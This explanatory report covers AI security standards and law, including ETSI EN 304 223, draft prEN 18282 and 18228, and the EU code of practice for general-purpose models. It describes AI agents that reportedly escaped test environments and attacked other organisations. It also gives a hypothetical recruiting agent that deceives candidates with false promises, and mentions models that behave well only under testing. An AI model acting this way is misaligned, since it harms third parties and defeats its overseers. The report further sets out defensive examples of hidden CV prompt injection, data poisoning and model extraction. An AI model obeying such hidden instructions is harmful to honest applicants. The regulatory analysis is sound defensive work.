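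Legislators can reward companies for following guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations through an internal review. To use it, a company must substantially comply with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. NIST couldn't have created this defence itself, but a state can by naming a NIST document in a statute. The defence requires a process for managing risk, so merely reading the catalogue of attacks would not qualify a company for it.

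Guidance can also serve as evidence of what a company should have known. KAN warns that a judge may conclude that a competent company would have read a standard's informative annexes, and the same reasoning applies to guidance. In 2027, a company would find it hard to argue that an attack NIST described in March 2025 was unforeseeable.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this more important for software. It treats software as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

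Suppose an AI assistant follows hidden instructions in an email and destroys a family's photographs. The manufacturer would struggle to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable, because NIST's catalogue describes it. Showing that the catalogue offers no complete fix would not help much either, since a defect can be well known and still unsolved. The manufacturer would do better to show that it had limited what the assistant could delete, though courts will have to decide how strict those limits must be.

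## ETSI's AI security standard and its separate guide

Companies that claim to meet ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, have to analyse the threats to their AI systems. However, the standard contains very little about what those threats are. ETSI put most of that information in a separate guide, TR 104 128, which nobody has to follow.

### From a British code to a European Standard

The standard began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the government wanted ETSI to turn into a global standard. On a companion page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the government committed to submitting the code and an implementation guide to ETSI, and then updating both to match ETSI's versions.

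| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | UK code of practice | Voluntary |
| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Requirements that a company can claim to meet; no national adoption |
| May 2025 | ETSI TR 104 128 | Guide without requirements of its own |
| December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements in a standard that national bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026 |

ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" in the April specification, grouped under 13 broad ones. The wording of the seven provisions on evaluating threats did not change in the December standard.

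ETSI did change the status of the threat descriptions. In April, it listed 21 outside documents, including NIST's catalogue of attacks, as "necessary for the application" of the specification. A company probably couldn't have conformed to all of them, because the list included both a draft and the final version of the same NIST framework, and corporate frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon. In December, ETSI moved all 21 to the list of references that a company doesn't need in order to conform.

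National adoption doesn't make the standard law. Estonia's catalogue entry for ETSI's standard lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. This suggests that, unlike the draft prEN 18282, it isn't a candidate to become a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act.

### What companies have to do about threats

ETSI addresses most of the provisions to developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and operators, who deploy or maintain it. A shop that builds a chatbot on another company's language model is both, so it has to analyse threats even though it has trained nothing. Data custodians, who control the data, have a few duties too. These are the provisions on secure design (5.1.2) and on evaluating threats (5.1.3):

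| Provision | Who | Verb | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-1 | Developer and/or operator | shall | When deciding whether to create a system, assess and document the need for it, its AI security risks and ways to reduce them |
| 5.1.2-1.1 | Developer | shall | Include an in-house data custodian in discussions of what data the system needs |
| 5.1.2-2 | Both | shall | Ensure that the system can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure |
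| 5.1.2-3 | Developer | shall | Document and keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts |
| 5.1.2-4 | Either | shall | Assess the AI security risks of external components |
| 5.1.2-5 | Data custodian | shall | Ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data |
| 5.1.2-5.1 | Organisations | should | Encourage employees to report security risks |
| 5.1.2-6 | Both | shall | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess their risks |
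| 5.1.2-7 | Either | shall; should | Investigate external providers; ensure that they follow the standard |
| 5.1.3-1 | Both | shall | Analyse threats and manage security risks |
| 5.1.3-1 | Both | should | Review the threat model regularly, and cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Not stated | shall | Model threats again when somebody adds or changes a setting |
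| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developer | shall | Manage the risks from functions that the system doesn't need |
| 5.1.3-1.3 | Operator | shall | Apply controls to the risks found, considering their cost and the company's risk tolerance |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developer, then operator | shall | Tell operators, and then end-users, about threats that the developer cannot resolve |
| 5.1.3-2 | Same | should | Include detailed descriptions, possible impacts and recommended actions |
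| 5.1.3-3 | Operator | should | Obtain assurance that outside parties can deal with the risks they are responsible for |
| 5.1.3-4 | Both | should | Monitor and review their infrastructure continuously |

(Model inversion means working out sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in that data.)

Companies must repeat the analysis when they add a new setting, but not when someone discovers a new attack. Only the recommended regular reviews would have prompted them to reconsider poisoning after Souly and colleagues' finding about 250 documents. Oddly, ETSI does require companies to update staff training when substantial new threats emerge, so engineers would have to learn about the attack even if nobody updated the threat model.

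ETSI also doesn't require anyone to write the threat analysis down, and clause 5.1.3 never uses the word "document". A company has to document security risks when it decides whether to create a system, and developers have to keep an audit trail of the system's design, but the standard only recommends including potential failure modes in that trail.

ETSI requires an explicit justification in a narrower case, when an operator uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model. The operator "shall be able to justify" the decision through documentation, for example by showing that there was no other supplier. It must also assess the risks, put controls in place and share the documentation with end-users. This is stricter than the IETF's rule on mass surveillance, which has similar wording but doesn't require designers to publish their reasons. ETSI could easily have extended the same duty to every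 threat that a company decides not to address.

If a developer cannot resolve a threat, a one-sentence warning to the operator would satisfy the binding part of 5.1.3-2, since the standard only recommends giving details. It is also unclear whether "cannot" covers a threat that the developer could fix but considers too expensive.

### What the guide adds

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives related threats, example measures and further reading for each provision. It applies most provisions to four kinds of system. According to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, John Sotiropoulos of OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, led the work on the original British version. Government officials and the UK's data protection regulator reviewed that version.

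For provision 5.1.3-1, the duty to analyse threats, the guide suggests the following:

| Example system | What to include in the threat model |
|---|---|
| Chatbot built on another company's model | Data flows, ordinary cyberattacks and attacks on language models. If the model accepts images but the chatbot only uses text, attacks through images too |
| Fraud detector | Attacks during development, such as poisoning and tampering with the model, and attacks during use, such as evasion |
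| Large language model sold to other developers | As for the fraud detector, but with a focus on jailbreaking (getting past the model's restrictions), users' overreliance on its answers, and the social and legal consequences |
| Openly available model from a small organisation | The same as for the large provider |

Overreliance is a useful addition, because users can trust a wrong answer without any attacker being involved.

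The guide also describes the written record that the standard leaves out. ETSI suggests documenting each threat in detail, with its likelihood, its severity and measures from OWASP or MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks. An entry for the fraud detector, invented here, could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Evasion. A gang finds out that the model rarely flags payments below 40 euros. |
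| Likelihood | High. Testing small payments costs the gang almost nothing. |
| Severity | Medium. One payment of 39 euros from each of 3,000 stolen cards would bring in 117,000 euros. |
| Measures | Add examples of this pattern to the training data. Limit how many payments a card can make in an hour. |
| Left for the operator | The hourly limit does nothing if the gang uses each card once. The bank should look for many similar payments to the same shop. |

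The last row follows ETSI's advice for fraud detectors, which is to tell operators about the remaining evasion risk so they can monitor inputs for suspicious patterns.

ETSI rates hidden instructions in documents as a high risk for a chatbot that helps with recruitment, but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The second rating is too low if "internal" documents include contracts and emails that outsiders wrote and an employee saved to a shared folder.

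The guide's best advice for systems that act on their own is to list everything the system can access and ask a security specialist what harm they could do to the organisation with the same access. The assessment should cover all possible states of the model, not just the expected ones. A company can make this assessment without deciding whether the most likely cause of harm is an attacker, a bug or misalignment.

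The guide is weaker on small organisations. ETSI suggests that larger organisations require a completed threat model before approving a deployment, but says this is "not applicable to small organizations", which can use reusable templates instead. That makes sense for a small shop's chatbot, but less so for the guide's own example of a small organisation that releases a model openly, because thousands of people could download it and the organisation couldn't recall the copies.

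### The threat ontology

In computing, an ontology describes the concepts in a field and the relations between them. ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), published as TS 104 050, defines a threat as a combination of an asset, a threat agent and a harmful action by that agent on the asset. A simple classification can record that forgery is a kind of manipulation, but an ontology can also record that an attacker often has to intercept data before impersonating someone. A designer can then see that preventing the interception may also prevent the impersonation.

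ETSI divides attacks on AI systems into those that make a model *do* the wrong thing, *learn* the wrong thing or *reveal* something. The standard's clause on evaluating threats gives three examples: data poisoning, which makes a model learn the wrong thing, and model inversion and membership inference, which make it reveal something. The clause gives no example of an attack that makes a trained model do the wrong thing, such as evasion. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the standard's introduction but not in this clause. The three attacks are only examples, so a good analysis would cover others, but a hurried analyst might consider only those three.

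Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee behind all these documents, presented the ontology in *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) as a common terminology that should be accessible to both experts and less informed readers. A company can conform to the standard without using that terminology, because the standard doesn't reference the ontology and the guide lists it only as optional reading.

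The ontology would not help much with misalignment anyway. ETSI limits it to software that performs specific, predefined tasks because, it says, anything close to independent sentience is probably decades away. But a system doesn't need to be sentient to cause unintended harm. ETSI does allow for AI as a threat agent, but its examples are people using AI as a tool, such as fraudsters who imitated a voice and stole $240,000 from an energy company. Two months later, ETSI warned in its guide about agents that choose their own actions and are "not fully predictable".

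### Whether an assessor would catch a weak analysis

ETSI refers assessors to another document, TS 104 216, for how to evaluate systems against the standard. In January 2026, Wired-Gov reported that this document was still in development, and it is unclear whether ETSI has published it since. It is therefore uncertain what evidence the document will require for the threat-modelling provisions. It could require only a dated document labelled as a threat model, or it could require assessors to interview the engineers and try some attacks.

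Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* describes how ETSI had already paired a flexible standard for Internet-connected household devices with a separate method of assessment. That standard deals with basic weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, and an assessor can test for those much more easily than they can judge whether a threat analysis is thorough enough.

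Automation would help only a little. ETSI (2026) has announced a general method for continuously assessing AI systems, arguing that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. A different ETSI committee produced the method, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Software could check that a company revised its threat model after every new setting, but it would have difficulty assessing whether the revision was any good.

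A recruitment firm could take advantage of this. Its chatbot ranks applicants by their CVs, using another company's model. The firm's entire analysis reads: "We considered data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. We do not train models, so the risk is low." An applicant could still hide an instruction in his CV telling the chatbot to rank him first. An assessor who had read only the standard might accept the analysis, because the firm analysed threats and addressed all three named attacks. One who had also read the guide would know that ETSI rates hidden instructions as a high risk in recruitment, but the firm could reply that the guide is optional.

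The assessor could still test the system with a doctored CV, since provision 5.1.2-2 requires it to withstand adversarial attacks. If the trick works, the firm has a problem, whatever is in its threat analysis. But there is no complete fix for hidden instructions, so almost any chatbot would fail under a strict reading of "withstand". ETSI sets no required level of resistance, so the assessor would have to decide how much is enough.

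The guide contains a partial reply to this criticism. ETSI says its examples are neither exhaustive nor restrictive and that companies can meet the provisions in other ways, which would be harder if the examples were binding. It also says companies follow the recommendations "unless they are not appropriate", but doesn't ask them to record why one was inappropriate. ETSI suggests using the guide to design test scenarios and test plans. An assessor who did so would probably catch the recruitment firm, but ETSI says that advice on verifying conformity is outside the guide's scope.

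Customers could do some of the checking. ETSI also intends the guide for buyers of AI services, and suggests that companies ask their suppliers for evidence that they follow the specification. A large bank can insist on seeing a supplier's threat model, but a small shop usually can't.

When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, it also promised a further report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. That report may well contain better advice, but as a Technical Report it would presumably be as optional as the current guide. It would be better to fix the problem in the assessment method. ETSI could instruct assessors to pick the threats in the guide that fit the company's system and ask how the company dealt with each one. The guide would stay optional, but the recruitment firm would have to explain why it had ignored the threat of hidden instructions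 in CVs.

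## The draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI

Companies can ignore ETSI's AI security standard unless a customer insists on it, but the EU's AI Act will oblige companies that sell high-risk AI systems to protect those systems against attack. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, that would give these companies a recognised way to meet that obligation. It covers attacks, but leaves most harm that doesn't involve an attacker to a separate draft on risk management.

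### What the AI Act requires

High-risk systems include those that employers use to select staff, those that banks use to assess borrowers, and safety components of products such as lifts. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. Three parts of the Act matter most for threat models:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. The provider must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The risks don't need to involve an attacker, but they must be ones that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users.
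- **Article 15(5)** requires the system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a pre-trained component), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The provider needs measures against these "where appropriate".
- **Annex IV** lists what the technical documentation must contain, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The provider must also describe its cybersecurity measures and any trade-offs between the Act's requirements.

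Article 15(5) is therefore a binding list of threats with five entries, compared with 30 in the UNECE vehicle rules. The words "where appropriate" give the provider much more freedom than a car maker has. The article doesn't expressly require the provider to record why it judged a measure inappropriate, and Annex IV requires reasons only for "key" choices. A provider that never thought about poisoning may not regard leaving its training data unprotected as a design choice.

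### How the standard would get legal force

Under Article 40, compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. The provider can point to the standard, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong with the system. If there is no such standard, the provider has to work out for itself which measures are "appropriate" and convince an authority that it chose correctly.

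A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gives a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the text and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. prEN 18282 supports Article 15(5), so following it fully gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 9.

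| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April and August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original deadline and then the extended one |
| 7 May 2026 | prEN 18282 goes out for enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment to the Act that postpones the high-risk duties enters into force |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the standard |
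| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

The dates for the enquiry and planned publication come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*, which also shows that the enquiry stage had been due in August 2025. In Germany, comments closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The outcome of the enquiry is not yet public. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

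CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure. If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry, it skips the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A serious gap that a reviewer found in June 2026 could therefore remain in the published standard. CEN-CENELEC calls the shortened procedure an exceptional and temporary way of meeting an urgent need. It is understandable after two missed deadlines, but it makes the Commission's review more important.

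Providers shouldn't count on another postponement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on whether the standards are ready. If CEN and CENELEC publish the standard on schedule, there will be less than 11 months for the Commission to review it and for providers to apply it before the first duties begin. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although different rules apply to systems for public authorities. A recruitment system first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

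### What is binding in the draft

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has 12 clauses and five annexes. Its list of contents, introduction, scope and many of its definitions are free to read, while DIN sells the full text from 149.80 euros. The headings show how the drafters have divided the work:

| Part of the draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 7 | Identifying vulnerabilities specific to AI | Binding |
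| Clause 8 | Identifying threats and linking them to vulnerabilities and measures | Binding |
| Clause 9 | Deciding which risks are relevant and which to accept | Binding |
| Clause 10 | Selecting and implementing measures | Binding |
| Clause 11 | Testing | Binding |
| Clause 12 | Documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests | Binding |
| Annex A.9 | Examples of threats specific to AI | Informative |
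| Annexes A.10 and A.11 | Examples of vulnerabilities and measures | Informative |
| Annex B | Recommended organisational controls | Informative |
| Annex D | Assets specific to AI | Normative |

A clause is "binding" here if it is in the part of the standard that contains requirements. Individual sentences in such a clause may still be recommendations or notes.

The draft sensibly makes the list of assets binding and treats specific threats as examples. Attackers keep finding new ways to tamper with training data, but a learned system will always have training data. A provider that starts from its assets can ask who could read, change or delete each one, and may find an attack that nobody has published. Annex D is only two pages long, so this shouldn't be a huge task.

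The broad types of threat are still binding, because clause 10 follows the five entries in Article 15(5). For each of them, the draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the threat, which makes 25 groups of measures. CEN-CENELEC defines a "control" as a measure that limits or manages the consequences of an attack over time. If a customer sends false records to a company that trains a model on them, the five groups could look like this (the example is invented):

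- Prevent: accept records only from customers whose identity the company has checked.
- Detect: look for a word or phrase that suddenly has a large effect on the model's output.
- Respond: stop the next update.
- Resolve: remove the false records and train the model again.
- Control: limit how many records each customer can contribute, so that the next attack does less damage.

Clause 10.6, on threats to generative models, is the shortest part of clause 10. It takes up about a page, while data poisoning alone takes up two. The definitions cover prompt injection, whether the attacker types the instructions directly or hides them in a document that the system reads later. Many high-risk systems now use language models, so their providers may need clause 10.6 more than any other part of clause 10.

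CEN-CENELEC also promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. This could improve on ETSI's standard, which has no required level of resistance. But section 11.9, on acceptance criteria, shares a single page with two other sections on testing and the beginning of clause 12, so it has little room for a threshold for each attack. Providers are probably left to set their own criteria, though a short general rule would also fit in that space.

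The draft has no normative references. A provider can therefore conform without following NIST's catalogue or ISO/IEC 27090.

### When a provider may use a different measure

The introduction contains four principles for interpreting the standard. Principle 3 acknowledges that security techniques are still evolving and aren't equally mature for every kind of AI system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures, "provided these measures can be justified by the provider in the technical documentation".

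This is close to UNECE's exception for technically infeasible vehicle measures, except that Principle 3 has no end date. The provider has to justify the alternative. It is unclear whether it also has to prove that the original technique was technically infeasible, as car makers had to, but a careful provider would do both.

The word "reasonably" will cause arguments. A technique that doesn't exist for a type of model is clearly not attainable. But a small company might also claim that a test costing 200,000 euros isn't reasonably attainable, and a large company might claim the same of a technique that makes its product slower. The principle doesn't specify how to weigh expense or lost speed against risk.

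The principle's legal weight is also uncertain. Introductions are normally non-normative, although CEN-CENELEC writes that the document "needs to be interpreted and applied" according to these principles. Principle 3 also oddly uses "can" instead of "may", the usual verb for permission. The drafters know the difference, because they changed "may" to "can" in the Act's definition of an AI system, citing how standards use verbs. Unless a binding clause repeats the permission, an authority could argue that the provider has departed from the standard and lost the presumption of conformity on that point.

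Losing the presumption wouldn't make the product illegal, because harmonised standards are voluntary. Annex IV allows for providers that don't apply them, as long as they describe in detail how they meet the Act's requirements instead. The provider would have to write down much the same reasons either way, but without the presumption it would have to prove more if an authority disagreed.

### The stricter rule in the Cyber Resilience Act

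The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, lists essential requirements, such as protecting stored data and making security updates possible. If a requirement doesn't apply to a product, Article 13 obliges the manufacturer to include "a clear justification" in the technical documentation.

For example, the manufacturer of an electronic thermometer could write that the requirement to protect stored data doesn't apply because the thermometer stores none, but it can't leave the line blank. The recitals give another example, a product that has to follow a widely used interoperability standard whose security features are out of date.

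The Cyber Resilience Act requires a reason for leaving something out, while Principle 3 requires the provider to justify what it does instead. The Act's approach is better at exposing threats that nobody considered, because an inspector can check the list for gaps. Principle 3 is more flexible when a measure is relevant but doesn't work well yet, which is common for learned systems, whereas under the Act a requirement isn't inapplicable merely because it is difficult.

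prEN 18282 could easily combine the two. Clause 9.2 deals with the relevance of risks and clause 12.4 with the documentation of threats, so CEN-CENELEC could require one sentence of explanation for every type of threat in clause 10 that the provider considers irrelevant. That would add little work for honest providers and make omissions much easier to spot.

If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer must then show in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The stricter justification rule is therefore relevant to AI providers too, although it often won't cover software that runs only as an online service.

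### A constructed example: ranking CVs

The following system, its provider and all its test results are invented. Employers upload CVs, and the system ranks the applicants for each job. It uses another company's language model, which the provider has trained further on recruiters' past decisions. Every three months, the provider updates the model with new decisions from its customers.

Such a system would very likely be high-risk. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists reviewing CVs and ranking candidates as typical high-risk uses, and notes that having a human formally make the final decision won't necessarily change this.

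| | Data poisoning | Model extraction | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A training institute opens customer accounts and submits false hiring decisions, so that the model learns to favour its graduates | A competitor submits thousands of CVs and trains a copy of the model on the results | An applicant hides an instruction to rank him first in white text on a white page |
| Relevance | Medium: the provider trains on decisions that it can't fully check | Medium: any customer can submit CVs, and a copy could help people find tricks that fool the original | High: every applicant can try it at no cost |
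| Measure | Check that each customer is a real company, and use at most 50 decisions per account in each update | Show the order of the candidates but not their scores, and limit the number of CVs per account | Read each page as an image, so that invisible text disappears. One model copies jobs, dates and qualifications into a form, and another ranks only the forms |
| Reason | The number of false records may matter more than their share, so a large dataset is not enough protection | Adding random noise to the scores would treat some applicants unfairly | No filter recognises every instruction, so it is safer to limit what an instruction can reach |
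| Test | Train copies of the model with 50, 100, 200 and 400 false decisions. The institute's graduates rise noticeably from 200 upwards | Try to copy the model with 20,000 CVs. The copy orders 88% of pairs of candidates correctly if it learns from scores, and 74% if it learns from the order alone | Submit 1,000 doctored CVs. Twelve of them rise by ten places or more |
| Remaining risk | An attacker with four accounts could submit 200 false decisions | A patient competitor can still make a useful copy | An instruction written as a job title can reach the second model |

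The reason for the data poisoning measure is Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. Their experiments didn't involve CVs, so the provider was right to run its own test. It should also repeat the test when it changes the underlying model, since the figure of 200 may not apply to the new one.

Model extraction shows where Principle 3 might be needed. Assume that the standard recommended adding random noise to the scores, and that the provider tried normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Take two applicants whose true scores are one point apart. Each score gets its own noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

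√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83

The weaker applicant comes out ahead if the noise reverses a difference of 1, which is 1/2.83 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations. The chance of this is about 36%. Hiding the scores also slows the copying, but without swapping any applicants, so the provider has a good reason to prefer it.

But noise is attainable, since an engineer could add it in an afternoon. The provider argues that the technique would harm applicants, which Principle 3 doesn't cover on a literal reading. UNECE's wording, which allows another measure when the listed one is "not relevant or not sufficient", doesn't quite fit either. CEN-CENELEC would do better to allow an alternative whenever the provider can show that it reduces the overall risk at least as well as the listed one.

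If 50,000 people apply in a year and 2% of them hide instructions in their CVs, the success rate in the prompt injection test implies that about 12 of those 1,000 attempts will succeed. Each success may deprive an honest applicant of an interview. The real number could be much higher, because the provider tested only the tricks it knew, and applicants will share any new one that works. The provider should therefore tell employers, in the instructions for use (covered by clause 12.7), to read the original CV of everyone they plan to invite.

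This record is much better than the recruitment firm's two-sentence analysis under ETSI's standard, but nobody outside the company may ever read it. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of recruitment systems assess their own conformity, without an outside body. The authorities can ask for the documentation later. In Germany, the request would usually come from the Federal Network Agency, according to Legal 500. A car maker has to convince an authority before it sells a car, but a bad justification for a recruitment system could go unchecked until an applicant complains.

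### Harm without an attacker

CEN-CENELEC defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against attempts "by malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities", a definition taken from the AI Act's recitals. It covers the three threats in the example but fits insiders poorly, since an employee who poisons the company's training data isn't a third party in the usual sense.

prEN 18282 doesn't address harm that an AI system causes without being attacked. Suppose past recruiters often rejected people with career gaps, and a CV-screening system learned to do the same. It now ranks many parents and people who have been ill near the bottom. Because nobody attacked the system, its provider could fully comply with the standard without fixing the problem.

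CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that problem and also went out for enquiry in May 2026. It applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever causes them. The provider has to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and then evaluate the overall remaining risk. Foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and can result from interaction with other AI systems. As in prEN 18282, the examples are informative; they list hazards and the harm they could lead to over about five pages.

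The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but CEN-CENELEC doesn't specify the levels. Our CV provider would therefore have to decide how large a disadvantage for people with career gaps is acceptable, within the limits of discrimination law.

#### What "model flaws" covers

"Model flaws" is the one entry in Article 15(5) that might seem to include failures without an attacker. The drafters took the list from the Act, which doesn't define the term. According to BSI, the British standards body, the original proposal for the standard was based on the AI Act and the Commission's request.

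In Article 15(5), "model flaws" is much more likely to mean weaknesses that an attacker can exploit than any defect in the model, including a tendency to mistreat people with career gaps. The rest of Article 15(5) is about unauthorised third parties, and CEN-CENELEC's introduction refers to the "exploitation of model flaws". The corresponding section on testing, 11.7, is called "Model or algorithm exploitation testing".

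For example, the CV system might give applicants extra points each time they mention a popular programming language. An applicant who discovers this and repeats the language's name 40 times is exploiting a model flaw. Even if nobody discovers it, the system still ranks applicants who happen to mention the language often too highly, but that falls under accuracy and risk management. The defect is the same in both cases, and the provider would fix it the same way.

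#### How the drafts deal with misalignment

The provider might next build an agent that writes to candidates, and train it to fill vacancies quickly. The agent could start telling candidates that they can work from home, which the employer never offered, because candidates who believe this accept more often. This would be a simple case of misalignment, since the agent would be pursuing quick acceptances at the expense of what the provider wanted.

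Training caused the false promises, so the case falls under prEN 18228. If a hidden instruction in a candidate's email had caused them, prEN 18282 would apply. Limiting the agent to facts from the job advertisement would help in either case.

A provider that doubted the risk of misalignment might cite prEN 18228's definition of the state of the art as a reason not to address it. Providers have to take the state of the art into account, but according to a note, this doesn't necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage", and much of the research on misalignment is experimental. I don't think this argument would work for the recruitment agent. The definition concerns technical capability, so it mainly affects which measures an authority can expect. Article 9 separately requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, and an agent rewarded for quick acceptances may foreseeably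 mislead people. The provider's argument would be stronger for more speculative forms of misalignment, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

The two drafts also take different perspectives on risk. A note to the definition of cybersecurity risk in prEN 18282 refers to harm to an organisation, whereas prEN 18228 is explicitly not meant for risks that organisations face. If a competitor copies the CV model, for instance, this mainly harms the provider, so the risk belongs in the cybersecurity file. Only the possible effects on applicants belong in the risk management file.

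CEN and CENELEC plan a technical report on how the standards relate to each other. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will contain neither requirements nor guidance and won't give a presumption of conformity. It could still help providers see which standard covers a particular harm.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, listed both drafts as still under development in July 2026. The division would matter more if the Commission cited prEN 18282 first, because providers would then have a presumption of conformity for their defences against attackers but not for their handling of systems that do harm without an attacker.

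## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Companies that develop the most advanced of these models can show that they meet the rules by following a voluntary code of practice. The code uses one process for both attacks and other causes of harm, whereas the draft standards for high-risk systems separate them. Companies that follow the code have to assess the risk of losing control of a model even if they doubt it could happen.

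### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires these companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. A systemic risk is one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use those models.

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security deals with systemic risks, and the other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

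A company gets less legal protection from the Code than from a harmonised standard, which would give it a presumption of conformity. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, but the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission judges those other ways, so it matters even to companies that refused to sign.

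In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. The safety chapter may never apply to many of them, because it concerns only a few providers of the most advanced models.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright rules "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of it and said the Code was too restrictive, as TechInformed reported. TechInformed also found no Chinese companies among the first signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the September 2026 list.

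### What the Commission has been able to enforce

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to request documents, test models, demand corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A company with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The fine would be for breaking the Act. A signatory that skips a measure in the Code does not automatically break the Act, but it loses its simplest way of showing that it complied.

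The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, asking developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In November, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

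Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Act's exemptions for research may complicate the case, because the agents escaped during testing, but the sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

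### Four risks that every signatory has to assess

The Code's process begins with identifying the systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues specify four that every signatory with such a model must include:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it easier to carry out such an attack or cause such an accident, or makes the consequences worse.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
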